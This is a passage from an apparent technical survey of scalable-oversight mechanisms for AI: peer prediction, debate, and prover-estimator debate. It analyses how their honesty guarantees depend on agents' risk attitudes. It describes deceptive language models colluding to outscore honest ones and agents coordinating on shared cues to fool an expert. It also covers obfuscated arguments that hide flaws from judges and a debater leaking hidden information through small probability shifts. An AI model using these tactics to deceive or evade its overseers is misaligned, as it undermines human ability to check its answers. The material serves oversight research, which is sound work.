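No axiom about ranking lotteries solves this problem. The highest possible payment is 89.76, so every agent that respects dominance prefers the uninformative equilibrium to the honest one. Honesty is only a Nash equilibrium here, so the overseer must also assume something about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

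Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, address the same problem for rankings. Their mechanism gives each reviewer a point for every pair of items that she and a peer rank in the same order and deducts a point for every pair they rank differently. They prove that, for a broad class of models of noisy judgement, an honest ranking stochastically dominates any other if the peers are honest. The proof starts with a false ranking, repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until the ranking is true, and shows that no swap makes the distribution of scores worse. But if all the reviewers submit the same fixed ranking, they can score at least as well without reading anything.

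Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rewording the items separately for each reviewer, so that reviewers cannot coordinate on a rule such as "put the first item on top". If strategies cannot depend on labels, no combination of strategies earns more on average than everyone being honest, and the only other combination that earns as much is everyone reversing their true rankings. Copies of one language model might still coordinate on a feature that survives rewording, such as answer length.

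Qiu and colleagues instead reward only improvements in prediction. A third model, the expert, predicts Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's. Alice's score is the increase in the log probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer. If everyone always says "high", the expert already predicts Bob's answer with certainty, so Alice scores zero. If everyone is honest, she gains log(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31, when the answers match and loses about 0.45 when they differ, for an average of 0.066.

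This gives honesty a higher payoff than always saying "high", but honesty is not the only equilibrium with the highest payoff. If Alice and Bob both report the opposite of their results and the expert knows this, they get the same payoff of 0.066.

They could score much higher by using a shared cue unrelated to their tests. Suppose they both say "high" whenever the question has an even number of words. If the expert misses this pattern, gives even odds at first and then learns to trust Alice's answer completely, Alice's score approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The theorem on peer prediction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each agent's report depends only on that agent's private answer.

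### When vagueness is safer than honesty

Paying for improvement also adds a third possible payment, zero. Alice is sure to get it if her answer is so vague that the expert's forecast of Bob's answer stays at 50%, while an honest answer gives her a 68% chance of gaining 0.31 and a 32% chance of losing 0.45.

A risk-neutral agent chooses honesty, but Ruth chooses to be vague. If she spreads her weights evenly within each quarter, she gives the worst 32% of outcomes a weight of about 0.43 and values the honest answer at −0.015. An agent with exponential utility is indifferent when its risk aversion is exactly 1 and prefers vagueness at higher values. The proofs of Qiu and colleagues use expected payoffs, so they exclude such agents by assumption.

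*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that several established mechanisms fail for agents whose utility is not linear in the score. One of them, the Peer Truth Serum, gives more points for agreement on rarer answers. If 10% of answers are "faulty", two agents who agree on "faulty" get 10 points each, and two who agree on "sound" get 1.11. Suppose honest agents agree on "faulty" in 6% of cases and on "sound" in 86%. An honest agent then averages 1.56 points, while an agent who always answers "faulty" averages only 1. But the agent who always answers "faulty" has a 10% chance of getting 10 points, compared with 6% for the honest agent, so a sufficiently risk-seeking agent will lie.

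Other designs instead give cautious agents a reason to misreport. Correlated Agreement rewards matches on the same question and deducts points for matches between different questions. With two questions like Alice and Bob's, honest agents average 0.18 points but have a 5% chance of the worst score, −1. Giving the same answer to both questions guarantees zero.

Paying in lottery tickets also restores honesty here for every agent whose utility increases with the score, as Miller and his co-authors had already suggested for risk-averse agents. But it makes the payment a much noisier measure of the quality of an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a mechanism that simply counts agreements, using a single lottery divides the ratio of the effect of effort to random variation by the square root of the number of questions. With 100 questions, the ratio is ten times smaller. Running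 separate lotteries on separate groups of questions recovers part of the loss.

They also propose a mechanism for yes-or-no questions that needs no lottery. The overseer decides in advance how many "yes" answers to count. If an agent gives too many, the mechanism randomly changes some of them to "no" before counting agreements, so saying "yes" to everything no longer helps. If each answer makes the same answer from the peer more likely, honesty stochastically dominates every other strategy. This guarantee fails with more than two possible answers.

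### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, from mathematics to law. The models wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert predicted the whole text. The expert's prompt included both models' answers to three earlier questions, to show how the two models' answers were related.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, including one told to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than rewards from a judge that rated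 answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Training used only the order of the scores, so a large difference between two answers counted no more than a small one. This matters for the theory because the theorem is about average scores.

Further experiments measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the models they evaluated had between 2 and 27 billion. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. In a separate test of quality, larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, tended to earn higher scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert.

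Qiu and colleagues found that weaker experts often resisted deception better. Their explanation is that a strong expert can predict an answer without help, while a weak one relies on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more and earns a lower score. But the pattern is not uniform. When they compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert evaluating a much smaller model.

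The scores were also a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge with 7 billion. When the scores were averaged over whole domains, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

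The method might simply reward answers that resemble the majority. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with models from three different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and found similar trends. They also found similar trends with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

Their second theorem does not assume a common prior. Each participant and expert draws a prior from the same population of possible priors, which may differ only by a limited amount. With enough participants and experts, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. The theorem still assumes that agents maximise their expected scores. It does not include the first theorem's claim that no other equilibrium gives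 higher expected scores.

"Enough" can be a very large number. Let *I* limit how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, and let *D* limit how far two priors can disagree about an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. If there are *K* possible answers and the guarantee may fail with probability δ, the theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

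(16(*I* + *D*)/ε) × log((*I* + *D*)/ε + *K*/δ).

With *I* and *D* equal to 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts are enough for a multiple-choice question with four options. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the number rises to about 1.6 million of each. Fewer may also be enough. The training experiment succeeded with four participants and one expert, but the theorem does not explain that result, so it is evidence about those particular models.

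Neither theorem covers agents that deceive together. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored below honest ones when they were in the minority, but above them when they made up half the group or more. A 360-million-parameter expert worked better against deceptive majorities. With that expert, a participant in any of the groups tended to score higher by answering honestly than by deceiving, provided the others' answers stayed the same. An equilibrium requires this incentive, but when three of the four participants were deceptive, the honest one did not always outscore them.

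## Debate with a winner and a loser: how little the guarantee needs

Peer prediction can reward agents that deceive together. Debate removes that reason to cooperate, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. The simplest form of debate also has only two outcomes, winning and losing, so its guarantee assumes much less about how the debaters rank uncertain rewards.

### The 2018 game

In the game of Irving and colleagues, two debaters state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements to the judge. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every argument about the two places, because each debater picks the point that most damages the other's case.

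The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This can be proved for some mathematical problems. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million), and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. Alice also states how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left for the judge to test. If Alice's total is right and she stays honest, Bob cannot win.

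Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

They also tried the game on images of handwritten digits, with search programs as debaters and a small neural network as the judge. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start.

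### Honesty at a reasonable cost

Bob can win the prime-counting game only if he knows which half is wrong. In harder problems, finding the error may take far more computation than making the false claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

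In the simplest of these, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A person overseeing an AI that drafts contracts would have to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was. The method is limited to reasoning that people could check in full given enough time.

People often disagree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning but leaves out one study, saying that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. As long as small errors in such estimates cannot change the conclusion much, Alice wins at least 60% of the time if she is honest and her conclusion is right, and at most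 40% of the time if her conclusion is wrong and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these two rates.

### Checking a random part of the argument

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol also works for arguments too long to write out, and Bob doesn't need to know where the mistake is. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if more than half of 600 published papers support it, and Alice says 400 do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 100 of her 400. If Bob picks one of the 400 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

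If Alice says that only 301 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 301. The protocol therefore limits how fragile an argument may be, and Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that hers exceeds the limit.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures this fragility. Each of Alice's sub-answers gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When Alice claims 400 papers out of 600, it takes 100 errors to reverse her conclusion, so each of the 400 gets a weight of 1/100 and ρ is 4. When she claims 301, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 301.

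Bob checks each sub-answer with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her errors would reverse it, so those errors have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore checks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

If the sub-answer Bob picks is itself hard to judge, Alice breaks it down further and Bob picks again. After *d* levels, the judge checks a single claim. If Alice's original answer is false, that claim is false with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

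With ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, one run catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. The chance that *n* runs all miss a lie is at most (63/64)^*n*, which falls below 1% at *n* = 293. Each run uses one human judgement, so this takes 293 judgements, while an argument with three levels, in which each claim splits into 600 sub-claims, has 216 million claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and the depth is 3, a protocol needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time.

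### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is clearly true for Alice, because if she answers correctly and has a sturdy enough argument, she wins every run whatever Bob does, and no strategy can beat that. Lying might do equally well against a careless Bob, but she would lose at least 99% of 293-run contests if he samples as the protocol prescribes.

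The claim is only approximately true for Bob. If he knew which paper was false, he could pick it and win in a single run, so random sampling is not always his best reply to Alice. But over 293 runs, sampling beats any lie at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy could raise his chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

Alice's guarantee holds only if her proof's sensitivity is within the limit. A proof that needs all 600 of its steps has a sensitivity of 600, so under a limit of 4 she loses even though the proof is correct. The developer could raise the limit to 600, but catching a lie would then take many more runs.

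The theorem also assumes a judge who never errs. If the judge gets 1% of claims wrong at random, an honest Alice gets through all 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. The developer would have to allow some losses and add more runs. With about 1,500 runs and a limit of about 25 losses, an honest Alice would lose the contest about 1% of the time, and a lying one would win about 1% of the time.

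Even when honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from verdicts. In some of its examples, debaters who cooperate learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who each try to win cannot learn them. For some problems where the best learner makes at most *m* mistakes with a reliable judge, *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *m* times *k*.

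### Which axioms the debaters need

Irving and colleagues assume that each debater maximises its probability of winning. By the two-prize result, reduction and stochastic dominance are enough to justify this assumption, without independence or risk neutrality. Ruth misreports her beliefs under the quadratic rule and prefers vagueness to honesty in peer prediction. But if she satisfies reduction, she debates honestly whenever honesty gives her the best chance of winning.

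Without reduction, the guarantee can fail. Suppose an agent weights a chance *p* of winning as *p*² and evaluates one stage at a time. It can make a false argument that the judge will accept 55% of the time, or an honest argument with two points. The opponent will challenge one of the two points at random. The judge always accepts the first point but accepts the second only 20% of the time.

| Argument | Chance of winning | Value stage by stage | Value if the agent reduces |
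|---|---|---|---|
| False | 55% | 0.55² = 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| Honest | 60% | 0.04 + 0.5² × (1 − 0.04) = 0.28 | 0.6² = 0.36 |

The 0.04 is 0.2², the value of defending the second point. The agent chooses the false argument although the honest one wins more often. Segal notes that people sometimes violate reduction but appear to satisfy compound independence, so they seem to behave somewhat like this agent.

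The problem disappears if honesty always wins. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice wins Li and colleagues' game whichever claims Bob picks, so she values honesty as a sure win whether or not she reduces. She then needs only dominance to prefer honesty to any strategy that sometimes loses.

A nearly certain win is almost as good as a certain one. Suppose an honest Alice has a 99% chance of winning the whole contest whichever claims Bob picks, and a lie has a 1% chance. The agent that squares probabilities values honesty at 0.98 and the lie at no more than 0.0001, so small distortions cannot change its choice.

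Bob depends more on reduction. He has a 99% chance of catching a lie within 293 runs, but his chance in any one run may be only 1 in 64. If he squares probabilities and evaluates one run at a time, he treats each chance as 1 in 4,096 and values the whole contest at about 0.07, so he would prefer a single 30% chance of winning, which he values at 0.09.

If the developer rewards each run separately, Alice faces the same problem. A lie can win 63 of 64 runs, or 98.4%, so honesty has only a small advantage. Suppose one in ten of the true claims Bob might pick is hard to judge, and the judge accepts such claims only 90% of the time. Honesty then wins 99% of runs. But if Alice squares probabilities and evaluates stage by stage, she values the hard claims at 0.9², or 0.81, and honesty at 0.81 + 0.9² × 0.19, or about 0.964. She values a lie whose supporting claims are all easy to judge at (63/64)²,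 or about 0.969, so she lies.

### Points instead of a verdict

A win-or-lose verdict also gives a losing debater a reason to gamble, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. In a debate, the equivalent may be a misleading argument that has a small chance of working. They suggest that the judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite score, so that such gambles lose points on average.

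Suppose Alice can accept a score of −0.2 or try a misleading argument that earns 1 point a tenth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. If she is rewarded only for winning, which takes a positive score, she tries the argument. If her reward is the score, the argument earns −0.35 on average, so a risk-neutral Alice accepts −0.2. A strongly risk-seeking Alice may still gamble. Graded scores can therefore discourage desperate lies, but the honesty guarantee then depends on the debater's attitude to risk.

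In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes a points system that is not zero-sum. A debater earns 1 point for a reply that the judge considers a decisive answer to the previous statement, and the debater who made that statement loses 2 points. A debater loses no further points for conceding.

The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten debater concede. If the penalty were 1 point, a debater would earn a point for a false reply and lose it only if the opponent had time to answer. The debater would therefore gain by lying whenever the debate might end before the opponent could answer.

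But the penalty can also keep an honest debater from replying. Suppose her opponent has lied and she knows why the statement is false. If she explains why, the judge accepts her reply three times in four, and she earns 1 point. Otherwise, the judge finds her reply unconvincing and then accepts the liar's answer to it, and she loses 2 points.

If the debater is risk neutral, she speaks, because her expected payoff is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. If she counts losses double, it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, and she concedes. A risk-neutral debater speaks as long as the judge rules against her less than a third of the time, while one who counts losses double speaks only if that happens less than a fifth of the time. Under a win-or-lose verdict, both would speak, because conceding always loses and speaking wins three times in four.

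A commenter on Demski's post similarly objected that the first debater could open with a lie and the second might concede, fearing that a false answer would defeat an honest reply. Demski later accepted that the post contains little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores.

Even one extra outcome can stop an honest debater from pointing out a flaw. The post quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik in which pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose.

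In Irving and colleagues' design, one debater wins and the other loses even when nobody can answer the question. A debater may say that the question is too hard and win by defending that claim.

### What the loser does

Once Alice has given the right answer and can defend it perfectly, Bob loses no matter what he does. If he cares only about his chance of winning, he has no reason to prefer honesty to lying. In the discussion under his post, Demski calls the honest equilibrium of win-or-lose debate "extremely weak" for this reason.

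In the 2018 game, both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules do not force Bob to lie. But if he has already committed to a different answer and the judge sometimes errs, he has a small chance of winning if he lies and none if he concedes. If he follows dominance, he then prefers to lie.

This could cause trouble after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that users of a deployed system should trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. If training has taught Bob to object even when he has no case, his objections will block correct answers. Irving and colleagues also suggest using the same model for both roles, so the model that answers questions would practise defending lost positions as well.

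Irving and colleagues reject solving this by rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

### What the winner can choose

The winner can choose among winning arguments to serve some other aim. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is using only true evidence, and still choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although the judge has not asked about the cause.

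They calculate how much a debater could reveal in this way in the 2024 protocol for judgements that vary. Alice has to state a probability in each round, and she shifts each probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. *K* measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to errors in these probabilities. If each shift is smaller than 1/(2,400*K*), an honest Bob has little chance of catching her, and her probability of winning changes by less than two percentage points. But the information she reveals builds up from round to round.

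The theorem's lower bound on this information grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift. Even with *K* equal to 1, this product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, so the theorem does not show that shifts this small would reveal much in a short debate. Selective evidence, as in the bridge example, does not require so many rounds.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady drift in one direction in Alice's probabilities over a window of recent rounds. With this check, an Alice who is right and does not shift her probabilities still wins at least 60% of the time. An Alice who shifts them by more than a set threshold wins at most 1 time in 150. A longer window catches smaller shifts but requires more work from the judge. The check would not stop Alice from choosing which true facts to mention about the bridge, because each probability she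 stated could be accurate.

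## Prover-estimator debate: a guarantee that needs best responses on average

In the prime-counting game, Bob can catch a false total only if he knows which half of the range Alice got wrong. But a debater can be sure an argument is false without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it when they tested debate with people on physics questions.

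### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One simple way to hide a flaw in an argument uses the rule of logic that "if A, then F" is true whenever A is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. She can defend each claim in the same way with new statements, and after ten levels exactly one of 1,024 claims is false. Bob knows that F is false, but he can only say that any single claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong.

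A dishonest Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees an argument in which every step she checks looks fine, and a debater who insists there is a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

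Debaters who are unsure about a step have to state probabilities, and a win-or-lose verdict rewards them for exaggerating those probabilities, as a contest for the best forecaster does. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters with a proper scoring rule and recommended training them to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Honesty then depends again on the debaters being risk neutral.

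### The protocol

Prover-estimator debate also uses stated probabilities, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake in Alice's argument. He estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. She can't do this reliably if neither of them can locate the mistake.

Let *d* be the number of rounds, and let ρ measure how fragile an argument may be, as in Li and colleagues' protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the game as follows:

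1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability *p* that the right answer is "yes". A random draw then gives "yes" with probability *p*. Alice gets 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the draw matches her answer and nothing otherwise.
2. Alice says whether *p* is too low (*a* = 1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0), and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines the results into *m*, which is 1 if the main claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't.
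4. Alice gets *a*(*m* − *p*)/ρ^*k*, where *k* falls from *d* in the first round to 1 in the last.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new *p*.
6. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice again says which way Bob's estimate is wrong, and gets *a*(*h* − *p*), where *h* is 1 if the judge accepts the subclaim and 0 if not.

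Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the largest depend on the human judgement.

Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 12 studies support it, and eight do. Two errors among the eight would reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. The debate runs for one round before the judge checks a study. Alice says "yes", and the table shows her average reward for three ways Bob could reply.

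| Bob's estimate for the claim | For each supporting study | First draw | Round 1 | Judge | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the claim but tells the truth about the studies, so Alice profits from the inconsistency. In the third, he stays consistent by giving an 80% chance that two of the eight supporting studies, chosen at random, are wrong. Each study then has only an 80% chance of being right, and Alice collects the difference when the judge accepts one. Bob does best by being honest. Alice would have earned nothing by falsely saying "no" against an honest Bob.

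The example works because the argument is *stable*, meaning that if every estimate for a subclaim is off by at most δ, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρδ. To hide an error of 0.8 about the main claim, Bob needs an error of at least 0.2 about some study. The reward for exposing that error is four times as large, which makes up for its smaller size.

### What the theorem guarantees

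The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. The first assumes that Alice's argument is stable and that the problem is *provable*, meaning she has a single strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim that can come up. An honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If stability and provability each fail on at most a share γ of questions, the bound holds on at least a share 1 − 2γ of them.

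The second part needs neither condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward over all questions to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small number that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Bob's estimates don't have to be true. They only have to be ones that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with uninformative estimates and looks for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that separates them from the true answers on average. It adjusts the estimates to defeat that test, then looks for another. A standard result on online gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, limits how many adjustments are necessary.

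Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers would take exponential computation. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and the limit includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about 69 billion for the 12 studies. A much smaller Bob may be good enough, but training has to find him without this procedure.

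The corollary about equilibria, Theorem 6.2, follows by comparing what Alice could earn with what she does earn. Suppose she is wrong on a share *w* of questions. If Bob's reply is within α of his best, she earns at most (1 − *w*)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η + α. By being honest she could earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1), provided that the argument is stable and provable on all but a tiny share of questions. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, her strategy is also within α of her best. Therefore

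*w* ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)ρ^(*d*+1) < 5ε,

when η is ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and α is smaller than that.

Prover-estimator debate requires more of the players than Li and colleagues' dominant-strategy protocol, in which Bob can follow fixed sampling rules. Here, he needs a nearly best response to Alice's whole strategy, including how she would divide up each question and when she would object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice.

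The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Even if the error rate is below 5%, Alice could lie about every question on a topic that makes up 4% of the training set.

### Gambles inside the payoffs

Both uses of α in the corollary compare average payoffs. The proof therefore assumes that both players are risk neutral, which implies reduction, independence and dominance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss other preferences, but the payoffs show what could go wrong if the players had them.

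With ρ at 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice is certain to gain 1/256, or about 0.004, against an honest Bob. Suppose she instead lies and splits the claim in two at each round, as in the logic recipe. This gives eight possible final claims, one of them false, and Bob gives each an 87.5% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she has a 7 in 8 chance of gaining 0.125 and a 1 in 8 chance of losing 0.875. Her average gain from lying is zero, so she prefers honesty if she is risk-neutral.

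Even a slight taste for risk can change this, because the reward for honesty is so small compared with the stakes in the last round. If Alice has utility e^(0.1*z*) for a payoff *z*, she values a fair coin toss to win or lose one point at only 0.05. Yet she values the lie at 0.0053, more than the 0.0039 she gets for honesty.

A cautious estimator causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, replaces Bob, and Alice commits to saying "too low" for estimates up to 83.75% and "too high" for anything above. If Ruth states the true 87.5%, she has a 1 in 8 chance of losing 0.875. She weights that loss at 0.20 rather than 0.125, so she values the gamble at −0.075. She values an estimate of 83.75% at −0.0375, a smaller loss, so she chooses it. Alice's lie now earns 0.0375 on average, almost ten times as much as honesty.

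Lottery tickets would again replace the assumption of risk neutrality with reduction and stochastic dominance, but they would make the advantage of honesty much harder to detect. If each debater's payoff were scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and their chance of the prize were one half plus half of that payoff, an honest Alice would win only 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the liar above. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 260,000 debates, compared with about 29,000 if the overseer paid the scores directly.

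### Players who refuse to randomise

Many games have an equilibrium only if players randomise. Under the independence axiom, a player who likes two options equally is willing to toss a coin between them. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) shows that players who violate the axiom may refuse the coin toss, and that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist.

Here is an example on his pattern. The column player pays the row player the amount shown.

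| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

If either player's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it, so an equilibrium requires both to randomise. The column player is risk neutral and will randomise only if the row player chooses U with probability 1/5. The row player values a lottery at the square of his chance of getting at least 1, plus three times the square of his chance of getting 4. He is indifferent between U and D only if the column player chooses L with probability 1/3, and each option is then worth 0.44 to him. But choosing U with probability 1/5 gives him a 60% chance of at least 1 and a 1 in 15 chance of 4, which he values at only 0.37. He therefore never randomises, so the game has no equilibrium.

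People do have such preferences. In an experiment Crawford cites, 45% of people's rankings conflicted with independence, and 41% of those conflicts showed a dislike of mixing. He proposes a weaker solution, an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which the row player knows what he will do but the column player remains uncertain. This equilibrium exists even without independence, but it fits AI training less well, because a debater that plays the same opponent thousands of times would probably learn how that opponent plays.

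The problem can arise in debate when the scores are graded and a debater needs to be unpredictable. If Bob always checks the first study, Alice can put her error in the second. If Bob reduces compound lotteries but dislikes mixing, he might refuse to choose at random, and then there may be no pair of strategies that neither debater wants to change. Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs such a pair, at least approximately.

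With only two prizes, a Bob who satisfies reduction and stochastic dominance has no reason to refuse to mix two options with the same chance of winning, because mixing them leaves that chance unchanged. Crawford's example also regains an equilibrium if the two positive payments are equal, which leaves only two outcomes.

Having one debater commit to a strategy first is another way to avoid the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give each debater a finite set of strategies. Bob has a favourite reply to each strategy Alice could commit to, and Alice picks the strategy that gives her the outcome she likes best after Bob's reply. This works for any complete and transitive rankings, so a Stackelberg equilibrium exists without the independence axiom. That equilibrium may not be honest, as Ruth's estimates show.

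For players who don't reduce compound lotteries, whether a Nash equilibrium exists depends on the order in which they picture the moves. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, assume compound independence instead of reduction. If each player imagines her own coin landing before the opponent moves, the coin only selects between lotteries she likes equally, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. If she imagines it landing afterwards, there may be none.

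### How much of the problem remains

Barnes was impressed by the proofs but doubted that they solved her original problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she wrote that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. A protocol can be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think prover-estimator debate accepted such arguments in her original examples. She also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which every step has to be right.

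Irving agreed and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to hide a flaw from him.

Barnes was commenting on the 2025 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in the main theorem, and the current version allows fragile arguments but greatly reduces what Alice earns for them. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so after three rounds an honest Alice earns one part in 100 million. Barnes's objection still applies to this reduction, and under the conditions of Li and colleagues' lower bound, better rules won't remove it. Alice can make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence for each claim, but the protocol doesn't check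 that the evidence is independent.

A similar restriction applies even without an opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for questioning a single model that repeatedly restores it to a saved state, so that its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. The method works only if the conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it changed.

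### A verifier that commits first

Another Stackelberg guarantee requires much weaker assumptions about the players' preferences. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains one model to solve mathematics problems and a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller verifier can check them. Sometimes the translator must instead argue for a wrong answer. The verifier commits first, and its reward increases with how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

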